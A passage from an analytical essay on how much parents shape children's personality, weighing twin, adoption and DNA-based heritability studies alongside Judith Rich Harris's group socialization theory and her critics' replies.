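If k were .5, the observed difference of .03 would imply that shared environment accounts for 6% of the variance. Tellegen and colleagues found it hard to believe that two separate homes, even somewhat similar ones, could be as alike in relevant ways as one home is for two twins living in it. They are surely right, but this only shows that k is less than 1. The stronger reply is that selective placement would raise the estimate from adoptive siblings and lower the one from separated twins, and both estimates are small.

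Another objection is that some twins "raised apart" were not fully separated. They were separated at ages from birth to four and a half, and some pairs had periodic contact during childhood. If contact makes twins more alike, it would raise the correlation for twins raised apart and hide an effect of the family. But half the pairs had separated by about ten weeks of age, and half first met again 34 years or more after the separation. Twins raised together had far more contact than any of these pairs and were barely more alike, so contact could explain the result only if occasional visits had almost as much effect as a whole childhood in the same home.

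Twins raised apart still shared a womb, and the review *Personality Genomics* counts prenatal influences as part of the shared environment. Comparing them with twins raised together can't detect these influences because both groups have them. This matters little for the question of parenting, which is about what happens after birth.

### Adolescents and the choice of scale

The main contrary result comes from Matteson, McGue and Iacono (2013). *Shared environmental influences on personality* fitted one model to data from adolescent twins and adoptees, because violated assumptions in twin-only studies could bias the estimate of shared environment. It used the same questionnaire as Tellegen and colleagues and found significant shared-environment effects on four scales. The next table compares its figures with Tellegen and colleagues' 1988 figures, which come mostly from adults.

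| Scale | Adolescents, 2013 | Mostly adults, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism (support for traditional moral and family values) | 26% | 12% |
| Absorption (becoming engrossed in experiences) | 15% | 3% |
| Harm Avoidance (preferring safety to thrills) | 14% | 0% |
| Alienation (feeling mistreated by others) | 10% | 11% |

These shares imply that a family one standard deviation from the average shifts an adolescent by between a third and half a standard deviation. Matteson and colleagues also tested whether twin and adoptive families gave different results. In most cases, a model with the same shares for both fitted no worse than one that let them differ. This gave them more confidence because the two designs have partly opposite biases. The test is less reassuring if the samples were too small to detect a moderate difference.

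Age is one likely reason for the difference from the 1988 results. Adolescents live with their parents, who can still decide what they do, whereas the separated twins in 1988 were about 41 on average. Effects of the home can fade by adulthood, as they do for cognitive ability, but the comparison above can't show that the same happens for personality, because the two studies tested different people and the 1988 estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 10 points for the scales with nonzero estimates.

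Estimates of family influence also depend on which scales a questionnaire includes. Traditionalism is at least partly an attitude, and the pooled twin studies also show far more shared-environment influence on social values than on personality, so a questionnaire that includes more attitudes will show more influence from the family. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since the questionnaire's Harm Avoidance and Absorption scales don't measure attitudes in the same sense.

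Narrower scales can reveal effects that broad ones average away. *The genetic and environmental structure of the character sub-scales* used 831 pairs of adolescent twins in Sweden and reported some shared environment for eight of 13 narrow scales, accounting for 7% to 23% of the variance. The results may also depend on who does the rating. In *Personality and peer groups in adolescence*, which used teachers' ratings of adolescents, shared environment accounted for an average of 11% of the variance. It was clearest for conscientiousness and agreeableness at ages 11 and 14, and it averaged 18% for the part of each trait that stayed constant over repeated ratings. The researchers suggest that teachers may notice something that self-reports miss, but a teacher who knows both twins may also rate them too much alike.

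I would not put much weight on any single scale, because the studies found family effects on different traits. The Texas study found them for emotional stability and the 1988 twin study for closeness and positive emotion, but none of these traits is among the four scales from 2013. Still, four significant results on one questionnaire are more than chance would normally produce. Matteson later kept largely to the usual view, writing in her dissertation, *The Search is On for Missing Heritability* (2016), that the relevant environmental factors are "almost exclusively those that are unique to individuals".

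### The range of adoptive homes

Adoptive families are unusual. In Texas, the adoptive fathers were about one standard deviation above the state average in occupational status and 1.3 above it in education, and the agency had chosen the couples as good prospective parents. If adoptive homes differ less from one another than other homes do, the correlation between adoptive siblings will underestimate the effect of homes in the wider population. Sacerdote (2007), in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment*, credits this point to a 1999 paper by Stoolmiller.

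The size of the error depends on how much narrower the range is. Suppose that shared environment accounts for a share C of the variance in the whole population, and that adoptive homes have only a fraction u of the normal variance in whatever matters. Adoptive siblings would then correlate at:

r = uC / (1 − C + uC)

If shared environment accounts for 10% of the variance in personality and adoptive homes vary half as much as others, the correlation between adoptive siblings is .05. If adoptive homes vary a quarter as much, it is .03. So a correlation of .04 could come from a population in which shared environment accounts for 8% of the variance or more.

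Adoptive families seem to vary fairly widely on the things researchers have measured. In Texas, the adoptive parents' personality scores varied about as much as those of the general population. Sacerdote studied Americans who had adopted children from Korea and found that the mothers' years of schooling had a standard deviation of 2.45, against 2.50 for the country as a whole. His families were better off on average, but about a quarter had annual incomes below $10,000 when they adopted, compared with 45% of American families with children in 1980.

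But agencies screen for qualities such as warmth and patience, which schooling and income don't measure. The families in Sacerdote's study went through home visits, adoption classes and criminal background checks, so his sample also largely excludes the most harmful homes.

Comparisons between adoptive families would also miss an effect that nearly every adoptive home has. There is a hint of such an effect in the Texas data, where Loehlin et al. found that the adopted children tended to be more extraverted and emotionally stable than the couples' biological children. Adopted children whose birth mothers had elevated scores on a clinical questionnaire were also rated more emotionally stable than those whose birth mothers were better adjusted. Loehlin et al. suggested a possible interaction in which children with genes that make them sensitive to their surroundings do well in warm adoptive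 homes but would have done badly in their birth families. This is an after-the-fact explanation of a paradoxical result.

### Schooling and drinking

The strongest evidence that adoptive homes vary enough to matter is that they affect other outcomes. Sacerdote's study is particularly good evidence because children were assigned to families on a first-come, first-served basis. The adoption agency, Holt International Children's Services, sent completed applications about once a week to its Korean partner, which made the assignments. Which child a couple got therefore depended on things like how long their recommendation letters took. Parents with only boys or only girls could ask for a child of the other sex, and Sacerdote adjusted for this. He also checked that the children's height, weight and age on arrival were unrelated to their new parents' income and education. Selective placement is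 therefore not much of a worry.

He surveyed the families in 2004 and 2005, when most of the children were in their twenties and thirties, and compared pairs of adoptive siblings with pairs of biological siblings.

| Outcome | Adoptive siblings | Biological siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Height | .01 | .44 |
| Years of schooling | .16 | .38 |
| Selectivity of college | .34 | .46 |
| Whether they drink | .34 | .36 |
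| Whether they are married | .08 | .05 |

Height is a useful check because a home with enough food should not make unrelated children similar in height. The shared environment accounts for 16% of the variation in schooling, and heritability is 44%, calculated as twice the difference between the two correlations. Drinking depends almost entirely on the home and on nonshared influences, and very little on genes.

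A share of 16% implies large effects. Sacerdote multiplied the square root of the share by the standard deviation of schooling, 2.15 years, and calculated that a family one standard deviation more favorable adds about .85 years of schooling. He also compared types of family directly, without a genetic model. Children adopted into families with three or fewer children and two college-educated parents got .75 more years of schooling than those adopted into families with four or more children and no college degree. The first group was also 16 percentage points more likely to finish college and 18 points more likely to drink.

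The results call for some caution because only about a third of the families replied, although a follow-up survey found no sign that parents with successful children were more likely to answer. The study also relied on parents to report on their adult children. Their answers about education correlated at .89 with the children's own, but for drinking the correlation was below .50. If parents assume that all their children drink as they do, the home will seem to affect drinking more than it does.

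Other studies attribute more of the variance in schooling to shared environment. Plomin and Kawakami cite a combined analysis of 81,894 twin pairs from 28 groups that puts the share at 31%. This may be higher than Sacerdote's 16% partly because people tend to marry others with similar schooling, which inflates the twin estimate. Selective placement might similarly explain some of the .37 for adoptive siblings elsewhere. Even the lowest of these figures is about four times the .04 for personality in the older adoption studies, though some of that gap exists because people can report their years of schooling more accurately than their traits.

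Plomin and Kawakami trace the family's influence on schooling to teenage decisions, which have lasting results. They report that in Britain, shared environment accounts for 47% of the variance in whether students enroll at 16 in the courses that lead to university. Students who enroll may get a degree, which they still have at 40 even if their parents' influence ended long ago. But people who fill in a personality questionnaire at 40 describe how they are at that age, so if their parents made them more sociable at 16, this will show up only if the change has lasted.

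## What studies of measured DNA change

Twin and adoption studies infer the influence of genes from how alike relatives are, without examining anyone's DNA. Researchers can now measure DNA directly in hundreds of thousands of people. The variants they measure account for about 9% of the differences in personality, compared with the 48% attributed to genes in the pooled twin studies. If twin studies overstate the role of genes, the family environment might explain some of that gap.

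### From DNA variants to heritability

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. People commonly differ at millions of single positions, called SNPs. Everyone inherits one letter at each position from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A genome-wide association study tests, one SNP at a time, whether people with more copies of a variant score higher or lower on a trait. Because millions of tests would produce many false positives, researchers accept only associations that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. Earlier researchers had tested a few plausible genes in small samples, and *Personality Genomics* reports that nearly all of their findings failed to replicate.

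Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, combined data from 46 groups, totaling between 611,000 and 1.14 million people per trait. They found 1,257 variants associated with the Big Five, all with tiny effects. For extraversion, one extra copy of a typical one of these variants moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. Thousands of other variants probably have effects too small for the study to detect, so a heritability estimate has to include them too.

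The method Schwaba and colleagues used, LD score regression, relies on the fact that people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. Each SNP therefore stands in for some of its neighbors. If a great many variants have small effects, SNPs that stand in for more neighbors should show stronger associations on average:

expected test statistic = 1 + N × h² × ℓ / M

Here N is the number of people, M is the number of variants, ℓ is roughly how many variants the SNP stands in for, and h² is the share of the trait's variance that all the variants explain together. With 600,000 people, six million variants and an h² of 9%, the statistic should average 1.45 for SNPs that stand in for 50 variants and 1.90 for those that stand in for 100. Researchers measure how steeply the statistic rises with ℓ and use that slope to estimate h², which they call SNP heritability. Differences in ancestry can create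 false associations, because groups that differ in their variants may also differ in culture. But these differences raise the statistic by about the same amount whatever ℓ is, so they have little effect on the slope.

A polygenic score uses the same data to predict a trait in one person. Researchers multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant by that variant's estimated effect, then add the results across the genome. Schwaba and colleagues tested their scores on people whose data they had left out when estimating the effects. People one standard deviation above average on the extraversion score were, on average, .19 standard deviations more extraverted than the mean, or at about the 58th percentile. The score explains .19², or 3.6%, of the variance. This is less than the SNP heritability because each estimated effect contains some error, and the errors accumulate in the score.

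### Estimates for the Big Five

| Trait | SNP heritability, all groups pooled | Average of separate groups | Corrected for noisy questionnaires | Polygenic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 9.3% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 3.6% |
| Agreeableness | 4.8% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 7.1% | 7.9% | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| Neuroticism | 8.3% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Openness | 7.4% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 2.9% |

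The pooled figures are lower than the averages because they include only effects that are consistent across groups. *Nature* published the study in September 2026, and Nature Asia reports 1,260 variants and a range of 7.4% to 10.6%, which matches the averages in the table. Polygenic scores have improved only modestly. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (2024), with up to 682,688 participants, reported scores that explained 1% to 3%.

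These figures could still include family effects if parents pass on both genes and surroundings. Researchers check this by comparing siblings. A child randomly gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene, so genetic differences between siblings can't come from ancestry, social class or anything else the siblings share. Schwaba and colleagues found that differences in polygenic scores between fraternal twins predicted differences in personality as strongly as the scores did among unrelated people. For years of schooling, predictions within families are only about 60% as strong as among unrelated people. A separate analysis of up to 50,725 people from 12 groups used only within-family differences and gave SNP heritabilities from 7.6% for agreeableness to 13.4% for openness.

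Another check uses the variants that parents did not pass on. If sociable parents make their children more sociable by how they run the home, the parents' variants for sociability should predict the child's score even when the child did not inherit them. Researchers call this genetic nurture. In 34,506 Icelandic parent–child sets, inherited variants accounted for about 96% of the polygenic scores' predictions of personality, compared with 75% for schooling. Michel Nivard, who helped lead the study, told Live Science that it had basically ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality (*1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*, 2026).

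In the older adoption studies, the traits of adoptive parents and their children correlated at about .05. If parents' traits affected all children that much, genetic nurture would account for about 5% of a polygenic score's prediction, which is close to the 4% in the Icelandic data. The Icelandic result rules out a large influence of a parent's trait on the same trait in the child, but it can't detect the influence of parenting that has little to do with the parents' genes, such as habits they learned from a book or a church.

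### Why measured DNA explains less than twin studies do

SNP heritability is low partly because large genetic studies often use very short questionnaires, which are noisy. When Schwaba and colleagues correct for this noise, average SNP heritability rises from about 9% to 13%. But noise lowers twin estimates too. Correcting the twin figure of 48% for a questionnaire reliability of .78 would raise it to 62%, so measured variants explain about a fifth of the twin heritability with or without both corrections.

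Non-additive effects could explain more of the gap. Association studies estimate each variant's effect separately, so they mostly miss the effects of combinations, as family and adoption studies do. If the right comparison is therefore the .22 from family and adoption studies, about two thirds of the gap disappears. *Heritability* attributes the gap mostly to non-additive effects for personality and mostly to the limits of current DNA studies for height. The association reported in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* offers some support, because recessive variants, which act only when a person has two copies, could produce it. Direct evidence is scarce because testing combinations across the genome takes far more statistical power than testing single variants.

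Rare variants may also explain some of the missing heritability. SNP studies mostly miss them, along with larger changes such as deleted or repeated stretches of DNA. Selection tends to keep variants with strong harmful effects rare, and Schwaba and colleagues found that the associations for personality cluster in genes that tolerate disabling mutations poorly. But Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard Medical School, points to a 2023 study in which rare variants explained an average of only 1.3% of the variance in traits. Other experts reply that the study's method captures only some rare variants, according to *Missing Heritability*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

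Gusev's explanation is that the twin estimates are too high. He makes this case in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *A Critical Introduction to Behavioral Genetics* (2024). For teachers' ratings of ADHD, for example, twin studies give a heritability of 69% and association studies give 5%. He concludes that twin studies either inflate heritability two- or threefold or measure something other than the direct effects of genes.

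He relies partly on methods that should pick up most rare variants as well as common ones. One of them, sibling regression, uses the fact that siblings share half of their varying DNA on average, but some pairs share 40% and others 60%. If genes matter, the pairs that share more should be more alike, and nobody in the family knows how much a pair shares. Relatedness disequilibrium regression extends the idea to other relatives.

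Estimates of the heritability of schooling vary widely. An Icelandic study estimated 40% from sibling regression and 17% from the extended method, with margins of 15 and 9 points. A British study estimated 14%. A 2025 preprint that used sibling regression in several countries estimated only 8% for schooling but 75% for cognitive performance. These results bear on personality only by analogy, and the analogy is poor because families strongly influence schooling and people tend to marry others with similar education.

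Eric Turkheimer drew a broader conclusion from a 2024 study of families in which the median heritability of behavioral traits was .048. He wrote that genomic information is a "relatively minor contributor to behavioral differences", except for people with an identical twin. *Missing Heritability* correctly objects that the .048 figure covers only the direct effects of measured common variants, so it can't show that total heritability is low. In the more recent *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer summarized Gusev's case with approval and put average heritability at around .3, based on the best within-family estimates. For personality, that would fall between the .22 from family and adoption studies and the .47 from twin studies.

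*Missing Heritability* also defends twin studies on the grounds that adoption and pedigree studies give similar results. This holds up fairly well for IQ and schooling, the traits the essay mostly discusses, but not for personality, where studies of other relatives give heritability estimates about half as high as twin studies do.

### Parenting that affects children differently

Another of Gusev's objections, which matters more for parenting, is that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability (quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*). His *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* lists these interactions among the influences that the standard twin model assumes to be zero. The example about conformity and college in *Heritability* describes one such interaction.

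Suppose that half of all homes are strict and half are relaxed, and that strictness makes strong-willed children less conscientious and compliant children more conscientious. The numbers below are shifts in conscientiousness, measured in standard deviations.

| | Strict home | Relaxed home |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-willed child | −.3 | +.3 |
| Compliant child | +.3 | −.3 |

Every child in the table would have turned out differently in the other kind of home. But if the two kinds of children are equally common, the average shift in each kind of home is zero. The shifts still add .3², or 9%, to the variance.

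In this example, identical twins have the same temperament and grow up in the same home, so they always shift in the same direction, and their correlation rises by .09. If fraternal twins' temperaments correlate at .5, their correlation rises by .045. The twin formulas then add 2 × (.09 − .045), or 9 percentage points, to heritability and 2 × .045 − .09, or zero, to shared environment, so all of the parents' influence ends up in the genetic share.

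Comparing adoptive siblings doesn't reveal this effect either. Their temperaments are unrelated, so growing up in the same home shifts them in the same direction half the time and in opposite directions the other half, and the effects on their correlation cancel out. A study of both twins and adoptive siblings could therefore find no shared-environment effect even though the choice between strict and relaxed parenting affected every child.

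*Personality Genomics* cites a finding that genetic tendencies toward sensation seeking were more strongly related to antisocial behavior among adolescents in more permissive homes. If children's genes instead alter how they respond to experiences their siblings don't share, the twin model counts the effect as nonshared environment, according to the review.

### Whether the missing variance would go to parents

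In *What is The Infinitesimal?*, Gusev writes that the dispute could end with the finding that twin estimates are wrong because they ignore gene–environment interactions, and that the shared environment has an important and complex role. It is easier to test whether the missing variance comes from ordinary shared environment.

Suppose that genetic effects are additive, and that twin studies overstate heritability because the equal environments assumption fails. We can then use the pooled correlations of .47 for identical twins and .23 for fraternal twins to calculate how alike adoptive siblings and separated identical twins should be for any assumed value of the true heritability.

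| True heritability | Shared environment | Adoptive siblings | Identical twins raised apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | about 0% | .00 | .48 |
| 30% | 8% | .08 | .30 |
| 9% | 19% | .19 | .09 |
| Observed | | about .04 | .49 |

A heritability of 9% fits neither the adoptive siblings nor the twins raised apart. It implies a correlation of .19 between adoptive siblings. Even on the Texas scales, noise in the questionnaires would reduce that only to about .11, and Loehlin and colleagues found .04. The adoption evidence is much less clear about a heritability of 30%, which implies a true correlation of .08 and is compatible with the data. That correlation corresponds to a shared environment of 8%, which would mean that a family one standard deviation more favorable shifts a child by .28 standard deviations. The main evidence against 30% comes from the twins raised apart, and there were only 44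 pairs.

If non-additive effects or rare variants explain the gap between twin and DNA-based estimates, the missing variance is still genetic, and none of it is due to parenting. Nivard suggests that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genes. In that case, the twin estimates are too high, but the excess comes from how twins answer questionnaires. In the general population, that variance would count as measurement error and nonshared environment.

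Interactions between genes and the home are harder to exclude, but data from separated twins limit their size too. Identical twins raised together share any such interaction, while those raised apart share it only to the extent that their homes are alike. The interaction is therefore part of the difference between the two groups' correlations, which was .03 in the study by Tellegen and colleagues, with a margin of about .08. It could thus account for up to about 11% of the variance, far too little to explain a gap of 39 points.

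Even so, an interaction that explained 10% would matter to parents. In a home one standard deviation from the average, a child whose relevant genetic tendency was also one standard deviation from the average would shift by about .32 standard deviations, and a child with the opposite tendency would shift as much in the other direction. The limit would also be higher if the separated twins grew up in similar homes. If their homes correlated at .5, the difference between the two groups would reflect only half of the interaction, and the limit would be about 22%.

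## Judith Rich Harris's argument and the replies to it

Psychologists who study parenting have found many correlations between how parents behave and how their children turn out. Parents who read to their children tend to have children who read well, and aggressive parents tend to have aggressive children. If the home affects adult personality as little as the twin and adoption studies suggest, these correlations need another explanation. Judith Rich Harris offered one in a 1995 article in *Psychological Review* and in her book *The Nurture Assumption* (1998, revised 2009). The title is her name for the belief that, apart from genes, what shapes children is the way their parents bring them up.

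Harris wrote child-development textbooks and had no university post. Harvard had dismissed her from its doctoral program in 1960, in a letter from the psychologist George A. Miller. In 1998 she won an award named after Miller for the 1995 article, and she read part of his letter to the audience (Harris, 1998, *Don't Blame Your Parents*). Her claims that parents have little lasting effect and that other children have a large one rest on different evidence, so one could be right and the other wrong.

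### Scarr and Baumrind

Sandra Scarr, a developmental psychologist, had already made much of the case about parents in 1992, when she argued in the journal *Child Development* that parents within the normal range are largely interchangeable. In her view, evolution has equipped children to develop well in any home that gives them what human children have usually had, such as protective adults and a community to learn from, and parenting beyond this adds little. She made exceptions for abusive and neglectful homes and for children who lack opportunities.

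Scarr explained why children resemble their parents with a theory that she and Kathleen McCartney had published in 1983. In this theory, parents provide both genes and surroundings, parents and other people respond to a child's temperament, and older children choose friends and activities that suit them. Given ordinary opportunities, children therefore partly create their own environments.

Diana Baumrind, known for her research on "authoritative" (warm but firm) parents, replied in 1993 that a normal home is not good enough. She objected that Scarr had not made clear where the normal range ends, and that differences within it affect how competent children become. She also worried that parents who think they have little influence will make less effort.

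Baumrind's evidence came mostly from parents and their biological children, so Scarr could explain those correlations by shared genes, without any effect of parenting. But Scarr's conclusion covers only the differences between existing homes, which leaves open whether a rare or new way of raising children would do better.

### Why parents' behavior and children's outcomes go together

Harris argued that the usual evidence for parental influence could arise even if parents had no influence. She gave Workman (2016) an example in *When life hands you a lemon, just bite in*. Suppose that teenagers who often eat dinner with their families get into less trouble. Conscientious parents may organize more dinners and also pass on genes for conscientiousness. Parents may enjoy eating with well-behaved teenagers, and teenagers who are up to something may stay away. Any of these would produce the correlation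 even if the dinners had no effect on behavior.

Harris (2000), in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, described two less obvious sources of misleading correlations. The first is that when one person answers questions about both the parent and the child, that person's biases may affect both sets of answers. In one study, parents and adolescents each reported on the parent's negative behavior and the adolescent's antisocial behavior. The two behaviors correlated when the same person reported on both, but hardly at all when the parent reported on one and the adolescent on the other.

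The second is that neighborhoods and cultures can differ in both parenting and children's behavior. Harris cited evidence that African American parents use more physical punishment than white parents, and that African American children in low-income neighborhoods tend to be more aggressive than white children. African American children in mostly white, middle-class neighborhoods are not significantly more aggressive. A study that pools all these families could make punishment look like the cause of a difference in aggression that is associated with neighborhood.

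Harris's next premise is that the correlations largely disappear when researchers control for genes. Her main evidence is twin and adoption studies. She also relies on a study by David Reiss and his colleagues, who followed 720 pairs of adolescent siblings, ranging from identical twins to stepsiblings, for three years and combined reports from observers, parents and the adolescents. They found that genetic factors accounted for nearly all the correlations between what parents did and how the adolescents fared. Parents did treat their children differently, but mostly in response to genetic differences between them. The families in the study were overwhelmingly white and middle class.

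She also found support in differences of treatment that have little to do with genes. Only children get all of their parents' attention, hopes and criticism, yet researchers have found no consistent difference in personality between them and children with siblings. Parents also treat firstborns and laterborns differently. *Children Don't Do Things Half Way* (Harris, 1999) describes studies in which at least half of the parents admitted giving one child more affection, and more than 80% of those parents favored the younger. If such favoritism had large effects on personality, birth order should predict personality, but large studies usually find that it does not. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of any one kind of treatment, but weaker evidence against smaller effects, which could cancel out because parents demand more of firstborns and are more indulgent with laterborns.

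### Learning that stays in its setting

Harris accepted that parents visibly influence their children, but argued that children learn separately how to behave in each setting and with each person. In her speech she gave the example of Cinderella, who has learned to be humble and inconspicuous at home but is so charming at the ball that her stepsisters do not recognize her.

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested children's honesty at home, in class and on the playground, and found that honesty in one place only weakly predicted honesty in another. Children who fight constantly with their siblings often get along well with other children. Babies who are subdued with their depressed mothers behave normally with caregivers who are not depressed.

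Harris used the same idea to reconcile two studies of spanking published in one issue of a medical journal in 1997. In one, mothers who often spanked their children reported that the children became more aggressive over two years. The other counted the fights children reported having at school and found that spanking led to no overall increase. Harris concluded that spanking may make children behave worse at home without making them more aggressive elsewhere. She drew the same lesson from birth order, which seems to matter when parents rate their children or adults compare themselves with their siblings, but rarely on other personality tests.

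Some children are shy or difficult everywhere, and Harris attributed this consistency mainly to genes. In one study she discussed, children's hostile and bossy behavior toward their parents correlated at .19 with the same behavior toward other children. Genes alone could account for this correlation. If they explained 40% of the variance in each setting, and the genetic influences in the two settings correlated at .50, they would produce a correlation of .40 × .50, or .20.

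Low correlations between settings don't prove that children learn separately in each one. Parents and teachers see different behavior and judge it by different standards, and noise in their ratings lowers the correlation further. The two spanking studies also differed in who reported the aggression. Trials of parenting programs can provide a stronger test of Harris's theory, which implies that teaching parents better methods should improve children's behavior at home but not at school.

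If Harris is right about settings, twin studies miss some of parents' influence. She pointed out that personality questionnaires measure what is consistent across situations, so an influence that appears only within the family would hardly affect the scores. She thought such influences could last a lifetime, and joked that adults who are tough at work go back to whining and bickering when they go home for the holidays. Parents would then leave a lasting mark, but mostly on how people behave with their families.

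### How groups of children pass on a culture

The theory Harris proposed, group socialization theory, starts with language because accents aren't inherited. In her speech she described a boy she called Joseph, who spoke only Polish when he moved with his parents at seven and a half from Poland to a part of rural Missouri where nobody else spoke it. Within about two years he spoke English without a Polish accent, although he still spoke Polish at home.

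The children of immigrants generally end up with the accent of the children around them, not their parents' accent. But people who move after puberty usually keep a foreign accent, and so do those who grow up among many families from the same country, because the other children there have it too. In Hawaii, the linguist Derek Bickerton interviewed people whose parents had come from many countries to work on sugar plantations. The parents had communicated in a pidgin, a makeshift language with little grammar. Their children turned it into a full language, which they could not have learned from the adults because none of the adults spoke it.

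Further evidence came from Simon Baron-Cohen and Ruth Staunton's study of autistic children and young adults whose immigrant mothers spoke English with a foreign accent. Of these, 83% had kept their mother's accent, while their non-autistic siblings spoke without one. The researchers attributed this to the autistic group's weaker drive to identify with peers.

Harris thought that children acquire the rest of their culture in much the same way. They sort people into categories such as child and adult or boy and girl, decide which one they belong to, and adopt its behavior. They cannot learn how to behave by copying their parents, since every society expects children to behave differently from adults. When children divide into groups, the members of each group become more alike and exaggerate their differences from other groups. She later told Workman that "peer group" had been a misleading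 name because it made people think of friends. She meant a category such as girls of one's own age. A child can identify with such a group even if its members reject her.

In Harris's theory, parents can have considerable influence if they act together. The adults who revived Hebrew as an everyday language succeeded because their children played and went to school with other children who spoke it. Similarly, the Amish keep their children together, and middle-class parents move to neighborhoods with schools they like.

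Becoming like other children does not explain why people within a group have different personalities. Harris attributed those differences to the roles and status that children acquire among their peers. In her example, one identical twin may become known as cautious and the other as willing to do anything on a dare. She predicted that such roles would leave permanent marks if they lasted long enough.

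### The case for parental influence

According to Jacobson's *Child Experts Doubt Theory Behind Book Questioning Parents' Influence* (1998), Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University, called Harris's work overstated, wrong and not new. He and several colleagues later published a detailed reply, *Contemporary Research on Parenting* (Collins, Maccoby and colleagues, 2000). They conceded that early researchers had often drawn overly strong conclusions from correlations and neglected heredity, but argued that newer research had better ways of detecting parents' influence.

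Some of Harris's critics put particular weight on parenting that affects children differently according to temperament. Jerome Kagan, a Harvard psychologist and one of her best-known critics in 1998, had cited a study of this kind, in which researchers tested infants at four months and identified those who reacted strongly to new things. These infants were more likely to become timid, but some were not timid at 21 months. Kagan credited the way their mothers had treated them. Strongly reactive infants were less likely to become timid if their mothers were relatively tough with them.

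Harris answered that a test at four months cannot control for a child's genes, because some genetic influences appear only later. A person's genes may give them blond hair at 5, brown hair at 25 and no hair at 75. A mother who is not timid may also both treat her child more toughly and pass on genes that make the child bolder. These objections make Kagan's evidence ambiguous but don't show that he was wrong.

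Collins and colleagues also described an adoption study that avoids part of this problem because adoptive parents do not pass on their genes. Adopted children with a genetic risk of antisocial behavior provoked more negative parenting than other adopted children did, as Harris would expect. But these reactions could not explain most of the association between negative parenting and the children's behavior problems, so parenting plausibly had an effect too. This result is harder to dismiss than Kagan's, but a measure of genetic risk captures only part of what a child inherits, and adoptive parents could be reacting to the rest.

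Harris's general objection to such interactions was that they can't explain why identical twins raised together differ, since the twins have the same genes and usually get similar treatment. This is correct, but parents could still influence some of the variance that twin studies attribute to genes, as the earlier example of strict and relaxed homes showed. Her stronger objection is that these interactions often fail to replicate. Plomin and two colleagues ran hundreds of analyses in an adoption study and found only about as many significant interactions as chance would produce. But small interactions are hard to detect, so the analyses could have missed them.

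Collins and colleagues cite a finding about crime among adopted children whose biological parents had a criminal history. Of those who grew up in well-functioning homes, 12% committed petty crimes as adults, compared with 40% of those adopted into families with environmental risks. Harris accepted that such findings replicate, but pointed out that the two kinds of home differ in much besides parenting, including income and neighborhood. She thought the evidence pointed to the neighborhood. Both sides therefore accept that where a child grows up affects criminal behavior, but they disagree about which part of the surroundings is responsible.

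#### Narrow samples and changing averages

Collins and colleagues also question the studies that found so little, citing Mike Stoolmiller's argument that adoptive homes cover a narrow range. He put the restriction at about 67% and argued that correcting for it would raise estimates of shared environment by as much as half. The 4% suggested by the older adoption studies could then rise to 6%. If the 67% meant that adoptive homes had only a third of the normal variance, the formula given earlier would turn a sibling correlation of .04 into a share of about 11%. That is well above zero but still implies a much smaller influence than most people credit to parents.

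Collins and colleagues also stressed that correlations do not measure averages. Height is highly heritable, yet Japanese immigrants to the United States were considerably shorter than their American-born grandchildren. Harris needed evidence other than twin studies to answer this objection. In *The idea of zero parental influence*, Harris (2006) recalled that when she was a child, parents routinely hit their children, fathers were rarely available and praise was scarce. Parenting had since become much gentler and more attentive, but she saw no sign that children were happier, more confident or less aggressive. If parenting had large effects, she argued, this change should have improved the averages. But her argument ignores her own rule about confounded evidence, because schools, media, work and family structure also changed over those decades and could have offset any benefits of gentler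 parenting.

#### Animals with foster mothers

Researchers can assign young animals to mothers, which they cannot do with children. Collins and colleagues describe rats that were less timid as adults and had weaker hormonal reactions to stress if their mothers had licked and groomed them a lot in their first ten days. Pups born to less attentive mothers also showed some of these benefits when attentive foster mothers raised them, so genes alone could not explain the difference.

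In a similar experiment with monkeys, Stephen Suomi reported that naturally nervous infants raised by calm foster mothers did well in large groups and rose to the top of the hierarchy, while those raised by nervous mothers were socially incompetent. This would be a counterexample to Harris's argument, at least in monkeys, because the mothers' influence would have lasted after the animals moved to a new setting. Harris tried to trace such claims and said she could find only preliminary work, with too little data to be meaningful, which she called "vaporware". The rat findings are better evidence that mothering can have lasting effects in mammals, but they cannot show how much ordinary human families differ in their effects.

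### From "not proved" to zero

Deborah Vandell, whose critique appeared in the same journal issue as Harris's 2000 article, argued that parents are one of many influences, along with siblings, friends and teachers, and that parents' effects depend on the child and the circumstances. She accused Harris of attacking the views that children are blank slates and that parenting has the same effect on every child, which developmental psychologists no longer held. Harris replied that she had never accused them of holding either view. She objected that they assumed parents have effects and asked only what those effects are.

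Vandell also argued that parents may still have some influence even if genes confound a correlation, and Harris agreed. But Harris responded that science should start from the null hypothesis, which assumes that a supposed cause has no effect, until solid evidence rejects it. She compared this to drug trials, where researchers assume that a new drug is no better than a placebo until the data show otherwise.

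The comparison is useful for deciding whether to recommend a parenting method, but less useful for estimating how much parents matter, because the older adoption studies are too imprecise to distinguish a modest effect from zero. Harris acknowledged in 1999 that behavioral-genetic studies typically find that the environment siblings share accounts for about 5% of the variation in personality. She attributed this to neighborhoods, schools and peers, but said she couldn't rule out the home.

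Harris gave three more reasons why she could not prove that parents have zero influence. Researchers might have missed subtle effects. They had not studied the worst homes, which might do permanent damage. And parents might treat their children differently at random, with important effects that nobody could predict.

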